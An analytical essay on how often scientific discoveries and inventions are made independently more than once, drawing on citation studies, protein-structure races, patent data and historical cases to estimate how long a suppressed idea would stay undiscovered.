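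In 1965 Price discovered a pattern in how often scientists cite one another's papers. Silagadze rediscovered it in 1997 and Redner in 1998, although Price's version had been in print for more than thirty years.

The objection about sameness rules out some multiple discoveries but not others. Those that remain can be hard to police. A censor who tried to keep Yule's model from recurring by watching only biologists would have missed Simon, Price, and Barabási and Albert.

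### Contact between discoverers, and the choice of cases

Some supposedly independent discoverers had been talking to each other. In 1884 Freud was experimenting with cocaine and suspected that others were too. Before breaking off to visit his fiancée, he suggested that his friend Leopold Königstein, an eye doctor, test whether the drug could numb diseased eyes. When Freud came back, another friend, Carl Koller, had done the decisive experiment and discovered local anesthesia. Königstein then claimed to be a co-discoverer. Freud wrote that he had spoken to both men about cocaine, so hiding his early work might well have delayed the discovery.

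Mathematics has similar cases. Whitty notes that the people who proved Wedderburn's Little Theorem, a result in algebra, were in close contact, and that the main ones were all at the same institution during the critical period.

Other discoveries still appear independent after a check for contact between the discoverers. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers. Seki's work was published in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713, both posthumously. Wimmer-Zagier and Zagier, whom Whitty cites, examined possible links between the two mathematical cultures and judged the discoveries independent. They also argued that the numbers are too specific to be the inevitable result of any general trend in the science. A formula that essentially contained the numbers had existed in Europe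 since 1631, so the preconditions were not mysterious. Still, this case is one of the best examples of independence, and it fits poorly with Ogburn and Thomas's explanation of why multiples happen.

Critics also object that the lists favor famous discoveries. Historians study famous cases closely, and people have more reason to claim a share in them, as Bell's rivals did with the telephone. An obscure discovery made only once is likely to be overlooked.

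Defenders of the lists can reply that obscure rediscoveries get left out too. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) gives the example of carbon nanotubes, which are generally credited to groups at IBM and NEC in the 1990s, although Russian researchers had independently reported them in the 1950s. Whitty gives an even less famous example, the classification of the semiregular tilings, a family of repeating patterns made of regular polygons. Johannes Kepler published it in 1619, and a little-known Frenchman named Paul Robin published it again in 1887, followed by the mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and the entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907. Rediscoveries like these are easy to overlook, so the lists probably omit many multiples as well as many singletons, and we can't tell from the lists which omission is larger.

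### Are almost all major inventions near-simultaneous?

Lemley, a law professor, writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. The claim matters in patent law because a patent rewards an inventor for something the public supposedly would not otherwise have had. If a rival was about to invent the same thing, the public gains little from granting the patent.

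The evidence is weaker than "almost all" suggests. Lemley relies heavily on Ogburn and Thomas, and says they found that inventors rarely have an idea that no one else develops in similar form. Their list of 148 multiples cannot show this, because it includes no singletons for comparison. Lemley also cites a study of 157 inventions, which found that most extended existing knowledge. This makes multiples more likely, but an invention can extend existing knowledge and still have only one inventor.

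Newer research by Lemley and Christopher Cotropia suggests that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. This is useful evidence that companies often reach the same idea separately. But a patent holder has nobody to sue unless someone else is using the invention, so lawsuits leave out the patented ideas that nobody else had. The figure is also weak evidence about timing, since a defendant who had the idea years later could still have had it independently.

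Lemley expects readers to object that only ordinary inventions are made more than once independently, and replies with histories of famous ones, including the steam engine, the steamboat and the cotton gin. These histories are more informative than a list because they show what each person contributed. But some show gradual improvement more than independent invention. By Lemley's account, Edison found a better filament for a light bulb that Sawyer and Man had developed, so suppressing their bulb might have stopped Edison as well.

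Lemley allows for singletons and says they often come from accidents or experimental errors. The evidence supports saying that many important inventions had several independent inventors, but not that "almost all" did. Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but not for the rest.

Lemley's history of the steam engine also describes an attempt to control an invention. James Watt held a broad patent, which kept rivals from using his design but left them free to look for others. One of the designs they developed to avoid the patent made steam engines practical. Selgin and Turner, whom Lemley cites, think Watt's monopoly may have hastened the high-pressure engine by giving his rivals a reason to revive a technology that people thought was obsolete.

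## How often is the same discovery made twice, and how soon would a missed one be made?

To measure how often discoveries are made more than once, a researcher has to start with a fairly complete set of discoveries, including those made only once, and count how many were also made by someone else. Several people have tried this with scientific papers, patents and famous inventions. Their results range from 0.02% to more than a third, mostly because they counted different things and allowed different amounts of time for the second discovery.

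### Scientific papers

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about how often someone else had published their results before them. Clancy reports that 63% said this had happened to them at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects and the risk was constant, the chance of this happening over a whole project was about 2.5%.

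Hagstrom had to rely on scientists to judge whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. The two answers are also hard to reconcile. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one, which is a lot for people still in their careers. The 2.5% may be too low, since anyone who had already abandoned a lost project would not have called it current. Or the 63% may be too high, if scientists remember partial overlaps as losses.

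Structural biology allows a much better count. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each protein has one right answer, so it is fairly easy to tell whether two teams found the same thing. Journals also require each team to upload its structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until its release, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the upload and release dates to find races in which a team had already uploaded its structure when a rival's version of the same or a very similar protein became public.

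In one case, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, raced to determine the structure of a pair of bound proteins that help break down toxins. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and the archive released it in June, two months before Leiden's. The Leiden team learned of the other paper while its own was under review, and wrote that the position of one protein against the other in Irvine's structure was "essentially identical with ours". Suppressing Irvine's result would have delayed the structure's public release by only two months.

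Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects in the archive. A team that had finished its work had a 2.9% chance of losing to a rival before its own release. That is low partly because the test excludes teams that were still doing laboratory work when a rival published. Many projects also re-examined proteins whose structures were already public, so no rival could have beaten them to a first structure. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) kept only the first structure of each protein and found that about 7% were in races. On the other hand, the method treats two proteins as the same if their amino-acid sequences are at least 50% similar, so they need not be identical.

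Structural biologists expect far more competition than this. Those surveyed by Hill and Stein put the chance of losing a very promising finished project to a rival at 27%. In the most comparable part of the archive, which covers races for the top journals, the chance was 8%. The biologists may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap. Still, the gap weakens Merton's argument from scientists' worries about priority, because scientists do have rivals but seem to overestimate the chance of losing to them.

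Two other attempts looked for signs of repeated discovery in published text. Painter and colleagues collected technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011, reasoning that a new term often marks an idea borrowed from another field. Of 3,488 terms that later papers used, 197, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because the count includes authors who used their own new term in two papers. Two people can also borrow the same word for different purposes, or pick it up at the same conference.

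Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite together in the same parentheses, as if they were interchangeable. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. Most papers could never have qualified, because each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full. Clancy argues that the true rate is well below 3% if at least one paper in 100 met these conditions, but at exactly one in 100 the same arithmetic gives nearly 4%. The method also depends on scientists' willingness to share credit between teams. Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that credit is not shared this way for technological inventions, so the method would not work for them.

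### Breakthroughs in citation data

Two papers from 2025 searched for multiples among the most important discoveries. Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it cites. It sorts later papers into three groups. *Nᵢ* is the number that cite the new paper but none of its references, *Nⱼ* is the number that cite both, and *Nₖ* is the number that cite only the references. The index is then

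*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*)

A disruption score of 1 means that later scientists cite the new paper but none of the work it was built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted those that shared a most-cited reference as multiples of one another. As a check, they showed that highly disruptive papers have the same field label as their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs.

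But two papers can both replace an older one without making the same discovery, and a field label such as "molecular biology" covers many discoveries. The grouping also doesn't require the later team to have been unaware of the earlier one. It mainly produces the lopsided distribution of multiples that counts against the simple Poisson model, not a rate that someone trying to suppress a discovery could use.

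The index has a worse problem with true multiples. Munjung Kim, Sadamori Kojaku and Yong-Yeol Ahn show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that one citation between two co-discoverers can move a paper's score from 1 to −1. With that citation, anyone who cites both papers appears to be citing a paper together with its source. In November 1974, for example, Burton Richter's and Samuel Ting's teams announced the same new particle on the same day, and each cited the other. Those citations lowered one paper's score from 0.085 to −0.11 and the other's from 0.80 to −0.64. They therefore put the second paper below a cutoff of 0.2, which the first would have missed anyway.

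Kim, Kojaku and Ahn built an alternative by training a model on the whole citation network. The model gives each paper two positions in an abstract space, one reflecting the earlier work the paper draws on and the other reflecting the later work that draws on it. If later scientists use two papers in the same way, the papers' second positions end up close together. Among 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society, the method identified 18,417 pairs of close neighbors published in the same year.

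The three researchers then checked the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations, leaving out review articles. In 34, the authors acknowledged that someone else had independently made the same discovery. Another 30 were by authors who had spread one finding over several papers, and the other 16 fit neither category. If the rate of 34 in 80 held for all the pairs, about 5% of the physics papers would be multiples. This estimate is shaky because nobody has checked the remaining papers, and highly cited papers are probably the most likely to report a discovery that was also made independently.

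### Patents and famous inventions

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office opened an "interference" to decide who invented it first. There were 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy treats every decision as a case of independent invention and divides the total by about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

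Counting every decision as genuine tends to overstate the figure, but it is probably still much too low. An interference happened only if both inventors sought a patent on substantively the same thing, so the figure omits independent inventors who never applied.

Rejected applications provide another count. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017, because the older patent already covered some of what the application claimed. Many of those applicants narrowed their claims and carried on. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections ended the application, so at most about 8% of patents were really reinvented during the decade, or 0.8% a year. Some applicants may have copied the older patent and hoped to get their own anyway. Other people who would have reinvented something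 probably looked it up first and stopped. The data also miss applications filed in the first few years after the older patents came out, when rivals were perhaps most likely to be working on the same invention.

For important inventions the numbers are far higher. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and kept the roughly 190 that date from 1800 to 1970. Potter then looked for anyone else who had worked on each one, and sorted what turned up into three kinds of effort:

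- **Descriptions** of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs did, but almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time.
- **Serious attempts** that used a workable approach. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
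- **Successes or near-successes**, such as the jet engines that Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed separately in the 1930s.

For 105 inventions (55%), someone else also tried to make the same thing. For 72 (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close. Neither share varied much between kinds of invention. The overall share was also fairly steady from 1800 to 1970, although multiple successes may have become somewhat rarer in the twentieth century.

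The 38% is the better guide to the effect of suppression, because a description or a failed attempt doesn't show that anyone else could have produced a working device. Even the 55% is well short of the "almost all" that Lemley claims for significant technologies. Potter had to make many judgment calls, especially about independence. For instance, Thomas Hancock developed his vulcanized rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so suppressing Goodyear's work might have stopped both. Potter generally accepted historians' judgments that two efforts were independent. And since people usually stop looking once an invention is public, some of the inventions with only one successful inventor might have had a second if the first had kept the invention secret.

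### From a rate to a waiting time

Clancy wanted to know how long an idea would stay missing if its discoverer dropped it. Suppose that the chance of somebody else publishing it is *p* each year. The chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Clancy takes the 2–3% from the studies of scientific papers and assumes that a project lasts a year, which makes it the yearly chance that a missed idea is found. At 3%, the chance that an ordinary scientific idea is still missing after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 2% it is 67%. If important ideas have a yearly chance of 10%, only 12% of them would stay missing that long. The table extends the calculation to a century and adds two lower rates, the 0.8% for patents and a rate of 0.1%, which Clancy mentions as a possibility if the 2–3% turns out to be too high.

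| Chance per year | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 100 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.8% | 85% | 45% | 86 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 5% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 7 |

Someone could often keep an ordinary idea quiet for the rest of a career just by saying nothing. Over a century, however, someone else would usually discover it, except at the lowest rates of rediscovery.

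The weakest part of the inference is converting a chance per project into a chance per year. Clancy notes that if projects take two years, the share still missing after twenty years rises to between 74% and 82%. The protein data could imply a much lower share, because their 2.9% covers only the time between upload and release, usually two to six months. If every later period of that length carried the same risk, the yearly chance would be between 6% and 16%, and only 3% to 31% of the structures would still be missing after twenty years.

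That probably goes too far. Rival teams often start at about the same time, because a new technique or disease has made a protein interesting, so they tend to finish close together too. If the winner had kept quiet, the runner-up would have published within months. But most structures had no runner-up, and there is no reason to think another 2.9% of them would gain one every few months.

A single average can also mislead by hiding differences between ideas. Suppose that 30% of ideas have a 10% chance of being found each year and the other 70% have no chance at all. The average is still 3%, but after twenty years 74% of the ideas would be missing, compared with 54% if every idea had a 3% chance. Almost all of the missing ideas would be ones that nobody would ever find. Someone suppressing one of the findable ideas would have only a 12% chance of keeping it undiscovered for those twenty years.

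Clancy also points out that the yearly chance of making a missed discovery may not stay constant. It may rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as scientists move on to other subjects. Determining which is more common requires evidence from communities that worked apart for decades, because measurements taken over months are too short.

### Why important ideas have more backups

Researchers choose problems partly by what they expect to gain, so problems that look important attract more people. Hill and Stein tested this on proteins by predicting how many citations each protein's first structure would earn, using only facts available beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The most promising proteins were in races more than 10% of the time, compared with less than 6% for the least promising. Teams also finished promising structures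 about two months faster. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how important hypothetical projects seemed, and researchers expected more competition for those that seemed more important.

The measured difference is real but less than twofold, and it is easy to overinterpret. The 10% is the share of promising structures that were ever in a late race, whereas the 10% in Clancy's calculation is a yearly chance that Clancy chose as an illustration and nobody has measured. However, the predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in citations, and scientists presumably know more about their own field than a formula captures. The true effect of visible importance is therefore probably larger than Hill and Stein could detect.

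Other evidence points the same way. Hagstrom found that scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a result, even after allowing for how much they published. More valuable patents are more likely to block a later application. The famous inventions Potter examined had other successful or nearly successful inventors far more often than the ordinary patents seem to have.

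Clancy concludes that science has plenty of redundancy in its main lines of work but little in its more peripheral ones. The ideas most easily lost would be those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for them, so if one person gives up, a long time may pass before anybody else tries. The telephone, which telegraph experts had dismissed, was partly an idea of this kind.

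Potter doubts that many ideas have been lost this way. The list of historic inventions includes some whose value people recognized only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. Potter calls this weak evidence, because nobody has separated the inventions that looked important in advance from those that didn't. A more serious problem is that the list cannot include ideas that everyone overlooked, so it would look much the same however many had been lost.

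Some research programs cover a field systematically, whether or not each problem looks important. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded consortia have solved nearly 15,000 protein structures, aiming to cover as many kinds of protein as possible rather than to beat competitors. Hill and Stein report that only about a fifth of these structures appeared in a journal article. Such a program can find a result that no ambitious scientist would have pursued, so an idea that looks dull may still be rediscovered.

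### What publication hides

Nearly all of these figures are for published ideas. Publication makes most rivals stop looking, because scientists get little credit for repeating known work and inventors cannot patent it.

In a direct example from the protein archive, Hill and Stein studied teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after uploading. They also added more structures to their papers and wrote more about what the protein does. They were more likely to use a technique that relies on a similar known structure, and the winner's structure had just become available. Many of them would presumably have published much the same result as the winner if the winner had not published, but their papers look like new contributions in the record.

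The US Patent Office used to publish applications only when it granted a patent, but it later began to publish them after 18 months. According to a study that Clancy describes, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones then fell by 5–15%. Apparently some inventors had been repeating others' work only because they could not see the pending applications.

The rates for published ideas are therefore probably too low for a withheld idea. That is why simultaneous discovery provides the best evidence, even though later rediscovery is closer to what a suppressor faces. Before either team publishes, neither has read the other's answer, so both are in roughly the position of people who might rediscover a secret. But in the data this period lasts only months, and a secret may have to be kept for decades.

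Withholding a result can also make the discovery harder to repeat, because other people lose the tools and starting points it would have given them. If a second route to a dangerous idea depends on work that would have built on the hidden paper, it may be a long time before anyone rediscovers the idea. None of the studies measures how often this happens.

### Where dangerous ideas probably fall

When people worry about dangerous knowledge, they mostly mean things like a new weapon or a way around somebody's defenses. The people who want these can easily see their value in advance, and armies and governments will pay for the search. Potter gives the example of smokeless gunpowder, which many people tried to make because the smoke from ordinary powder was such a nuisance. For ideas like that, a 10% yearly chance of discovery is probably a better guess than 2%, and it could easily be higher.

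This is still a guess, because importance increases the number of people who try but doesn't make the problem any easier. In Potter's count, other people had also attempted 105 of the inventions, and for 33 of those nobody else succeeded or came close. One of the 33 was ammonia synthesis, which was plainly valuable, yet only Haber and Bosch achieved it. A dangerous idea might be similarly hard.

Other ideas may not look dangerous until someone has them. A result in pure mathematics that perhaps only a handful of people cared about might later break a code that banks depend on. Such an idea could stay near the bottom of the range for decades.

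Danger also affects people's motives. Scientists who work for citations may avoid a subject on which they cannot publish, which would lower the rate of rediscovery. A ban could also raise the rate, because people would learn from it that there is something worth finding. Under a custodian AI, anyone who wanted to be rid of the AI would have an obvious reason to look for the science it had forbidden.

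No database records dangerous discoveries the way the Protein Data Bank records protein structures. Protein structures and patents are mostly harmless, and Potter's list contains only inventions that became public. A dangerous idea that one person found and kept secret would not appear in any of these counts unless somebody else found it too.

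## What must exist before an idea can be found, and how long can it still wait?

Nobody could have built a working airplane in 1700, because no engine was both light and powerful enough. An idea cannot be rediscovered while a precondition like this is missing. Someone trying to suppress an idea might therefore do better to remove something it depends on than to remove the idea itself. Whether that would work depends on how hard the precondition is to replace, and on how long ideas go undiscovered anyway once everything they need is available.

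### How the stock of inventions grows

In 1922 Ogburn described inventions as products of a "cultural base", the stock of tools, materials and knowledge a society has accumulated. The telegraph, for example, combined existing batteries, coils and circuits. Ogburn compared the growth of this stock to compound interest, because each invention gives later inventors more to work with. He expected the growth to be uneven, since a few inventions, such as steam power, lead to many more new inventions than others do.

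Ogburn admitted that he could not list every precondition of an invention. He thought people had probably invented the wheel only once, and rolling logs and tame animals did not seem enough to explain why it was invented where it was. He also noticed that different societies can reach the same invention by different routes, so a suppressor who blocked one route might leave another open.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he defines it for chemistry as the set of new molecules that existing ones can produce, and extends the idea to technology. Things two steps away come within reach only after somebody takes the first step.

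Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, turn this into a mathematical model. Every group of existing items has some chance of producing a new one, and larger groups are less productive. In the simplest version, a group of *i* items produces new items at a rate of *Pαⁱ*, where *P* and *α* are fixed numbers. Adding up all the groups that *n* items can form gives the total rate:

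*P*[(1 + *α*)ⁿ − 1]

If *P* is 1 and *α* is 0.01, ten items produce about 0.1 new items per unit of time, 100 items produce 1.7, and 200 items produce 6.3. Growth is slow for a long time and then explosive. Starting from ten items, the number becomes infinite after 242 units of time on average, and about 195 of those pass before it reaches 100.

In this example, destroying half of a stock of 200 items would cut the rate of invention by almost three quarters. The model assumes that all groups of the same size are equally promising, which isn't true of real ones, so the figure only roughly indicates that broad destruction slows discovery more than proportionately. When items can also disappear, the stock eventually either grows explosively or dies out, so anyone who wanted to hold technology at a fixed level would have to keep adjusting the rates.

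### Could anyone pick the right precondition to remove?

Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, argues that nobody can list future innovations, partly because things acquire unintended uses. The Romans, for example, had machines for throwing heavy rocks but no idea of a cruise missile. If that is right, an enforcer can't reliably tell which of today's harmless tools a dangerous idea will need.

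In *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, the physicist Charles Townes (1993) describes a good test of such foresight. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt asked leading American scientists and engineers which technical fields would matter most over the next 25 years. Their 1937 report sensibly recommended plant breeding and synthetic rubber, but left out nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet aircraft, rockets, radar and computers. Alexander Fleming had done his work on antibiotics about eight years before the report, and scientists discovered nuclear fission one year after it. Townes doubted that many people at the time would have written a better report.

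Modern forecasters have more data, including the codes patent offices use to label the technologies in each patent. In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to treat these codes as words, then measured how similar the contexts of any two codes were. Pairs of codes that first appeared on the same patent in 2023 already had more similar contexts in 2006 than random pairs did. In a separate test with patents from 2006 to 2010, the model ranked a pair that later combined above a pair that didn't about 94% of the time.

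This would be less useful to an enforcer than it sounds. Only one pair in 20,000 counted as a real combination in that test, so someone who watched the top 1% of pairs would face at least 199 false alarms for each true one. The codes are also so broad that the method can indicate that two fields will probably be combined, but not what people will invent by combining them, so Kauffman's objection still mostly applies.

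### Ideas that came late

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) discusses inventions that people could have made much earlier. It reports that Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to work out when a wide range of inventions first became feasible, and that most arrived quite soon afterward. The airplane needed an engine that appeared around 1880, so it was feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The essay calls this "only just behind", but a delay of some fifteen years would be useful to anyone trying to suppress an invention.

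The stethoscope, reinforced concrete and general anesthesia were among the inventions that came longest after they first became possible. The first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons did not take up anesthesia until the 1840s. Such long delays are rare, and some apparent ones are explained when a historian finds that something the invention needed did not yet exist.

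The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, shows how hard it is to tell when an idea could first have been found. It depends on stimulated emission, which Einstein described in 1916. When light or microwaves of the right frequency strike a molecule that already has extra energy, the molecule releases that energy as an exact copy of the incoming radiation. In a reflecting chamber, the copies trigger more copies. Lindau Nobel Mediatheque's *Charles Hard Townes* reports that many people who worked on the maser believed it could have been invented at any time in the 1920s, 1930s or 1940s.

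Disbelief explains some of the delay. According to the Lindau account, many theorists thought stimulated emission was a mathematical trick, and there was no evidence of it at the time. Optica, the optics society, says instead that experiments confirmed the effect in the 1920s but it seemed to be of only academic interest. In 1939, Valentin Fabrikant proposed using stimulated emission to amplify light, but he did not pursue the idea. Other physicists thought quantum mechanics ruled out the very pure frequency that Townes wanted.

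In April 1951 Townes realized that the real obstacle was getting more molecules into the high-energy state than the low one, since otherwise the molecules would absorb more radiation than they emitted. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, had already found a way to separate molecules in the two states. Rabi later came to Townes's office with another senior physicist and told Townes to stop wasting money. The first maser worked in 1954.

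But Townes's own lecture suggests that something else had been missing. Before the Second World War, he recalled, physicists knew little about the latest electrical engineering. The war put many of them to work on radar, and afterward they could get surplus radar equipment free. Two groups soon discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, the effect behind MRI scans. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in the Soviet Union, and Joseph Weber in Maryland, had described the principles of the maser by 1952. Nobody had got that far in the previous three decades, so three separate efforts in about a year would be a strange coincidence if nothing had changed since the 1920s. The maser was therefore probably late by less than thirty years.

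An idea can also be overlooked because nobody needs it yet. In 1870 Camille Jordan published most of what is now the O'Nan–Scott theorem, a result about symmetry. Other mathematicians overlooked it until Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott each proved the theorem in 1979. Peter Cameron, whom Whitty quotes, suspects that the result was not much use until mathematicians could combine it with a new classification of finite groups.

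Sometimes the people with an idea don't meet the people with the equipment to test it. In the late 1940s George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman worked out that the Big Bang should have left faint radiation everywhere. They thought it was undetectable, and according to Townes, the experimenters who could have looked for it apparently never read their paper. Robert Dicke later worked out the prediction again. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson then found the radiation in the 1960s while studying radio noise at Bell Labs, unaware of either prediction.

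### Mendel's thirty-four years

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, now in the Czech Republic, spent about eight years breeding peas. When he crossed plants that had round seeds with plants that had wrinkled ones, all the offspring had round seeds. He then let these hybrids fertilize themselves and got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. Mendel proposed that each plant has two factors for seed shape and passes on one of them at random. If *R* makes seeds round and *r* makes them wrinkled, a hybrid is *Rr*, and its offspring are *RR*, *Rr*, *rR* and *rr* in equal numbers. Only *rr* is wrinkled, because one *R* is enough to make a seed round.

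Mendel presented his work on heredity in 1865 and published it in 1866, but hardly anyone paid attention for thirty-four years. Then three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, all published similar results in the spring of 1900.

The three had all read Mendel before publishing, so this is not an ideal case of later rediscovery. Correns said the explanation had come to him in the autumn of 1899, but his notes show he had read Mendel's paper in 1896. He had also studied under Carl Nägeli, who had exchanged letters with Mendel for years. De Vries used Mendel's terms but did not mention him in the first of his 1900 papers to appear, and historians still disagree about whether he had found the explanation for himself. Many historians don't count Tschermak as a rediscoverer because his papers don't show that he understood the explanation. William Spillman, an American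 wheat breeder, may be a better example. He reported similar patterns in 1901, apparently without having heard of Mendel.

If someone had burned every copy of Mendel's paper in 1866, other people would probably still have noticed the three-to-one ratio around 1900, because several were crossing plants and counting the offspring. Explaining the ratio might have taken longer. Darwin had counted 88 normal snapdragons and 37 abnormal ones in the second generation of a cross, but drew no conclusion from the numbers.

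By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes move during cell division and were arguing about whether particles carried heredity. They had done neither when Mendel published in 1866. Mendel didn't need these advances to make his discovery, but other biologists may have needed them before they would care about it.

### Communities that worked apart

Mendel's paper was available in libraries, but war, politics and oceans have cut other people off more completely from each other's work. Those cases can show whether two groups make the same discoveries independently.

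During the First World War, scientists received journals from enemy countries more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also translated paper titles into English and measured their similarity. Before the war, a paper was about as similar to its closest matches from the opposing countries as to its closest matches at home. Similarity between papers from opposing sides then declined each year until the war ended and did not fully recover afterward.

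So the two sides drifted into different subjects instead of repeating each other's work. This may be partly because governments had moved many scientists into war research. A few years is also too short to tell whether either side would eventually have found what the other had.

The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also describes, studied how Soviet and American mathematics diverged. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed subjects that Americans worked on far less than you would expect from the number of American mathematicians. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet mathematician then told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems.

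American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more once the isolation ended, but Clancy notes that the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. The most important Soviet ideas may have already reached the West, where publishers translated many Soviet papers, or Americans may have found them independently.

They did find at least one very important result independently. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a fast method for this problem would provide a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Leonid Levin found something roughly equivalent in Moscow at about the same time and published it in 1973. Whitty thinks that Jack Edmonds, barely seventy miles from Cook, would or could have found it too. Researchers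 in both countries badly wanted better methods for scheduling and planning, so it is not surprising that this result had several potential discoverers while Diaconis's problem had none in America.

Prehistory provides longer separations. People began farming independently in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes, New Guinea and eastern North America, and probably elsewhere. Humans had existed for perhaps 300,000 years by then. A common explanation for the wait is that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and unstable for farming, and the air had too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. After conditions improved about 11,700 years ago, people in at least six regions began farming within about 7,000 years.

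Writing appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BCE, in China by about 1200 BCE and in Mesoamerica by about 500 BCE. The Mesoamerican case is the most clearly independent. Egyptian writing is nearly as old as Mesopotamian, but the two regions were in contact. The Inca governed a large empire without writing as we usually understand it, keeping records on knotted cords. So even a strong need and an organized state did not guarantee that people would invent writing.

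The Americas also help with Ogburn's puzzle about the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but archaeologists have found no carts there. Without horses or oxen to pull a cart, few people would have had much reason to build one.

*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay defending technological inevitability, treats parallels between continents as evidence that technology develops in a set order. These parallels are fairly good evidence that some inventions recur, but they also show that one society can lack an invention for thousands of years after another has it.

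### Would a different history have produced the same science?

The philosopher Ian Hacking called the two sides of this dispute inevitabilists and contingentists. An inevitabilist believes that any successful investigation of a question would reach results equivalent to ours. A contingentist believes that physicists, for example, could have developed an equally successful physics that had no quarks and was not equivalent to ours.

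Hacking's inevitabilist assumes that somebody asks the question and answers it. One could therefore firmly believe that the content of science is inevitable and still expect a suppressed idea to stay missing for a thousand years. *Progression of the Inevitable* makes the stronger claim that inventions appear roughly when they become possible. It holds that the electric light bulb was inevitable, though Edison's particular bulb was not, and concedes that proof would require rerunning history.

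One of the essay's better examples is the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Six teams derived it separately during the Second World War, in different notation and with different emphases. But they all started from the same published physics of the late 1930s, so their agreement is mainly evidence about the last step, from that physics to the formula. Some of the other examples are careless. The essay suggests that Jean-Baptiste Lamarck might have discovered natural selection if Darwin and Wallace had both died young, but Lamarck died in 1829.

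The historian Gregory Radick argues in detail that genetics could have developed differently in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), a book about the field's early years. The Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected to the new Mendelism because real peas come in many shades between yellow and green, and because a trait depends on the environment and the rest of the organism as well as on inherited factors. Weldon died in 1906 with a book on inheritance unfinished. Radick thinks biologists could have built genetics around this interaction and treated Mendel's ratios as a special case. He and his colleagues taught a course along these lines. Their students became less inclined to believe that genes determine traits, while the views of students in a conventional course changed little.

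The course shows that people can teach such a genetics, but it doesn't show that researchers would have done equally well with it. Inevitabilists can fairly ask for a rival science that works as well as the real one, and contingentists can reply that nobody has funded one for a century.

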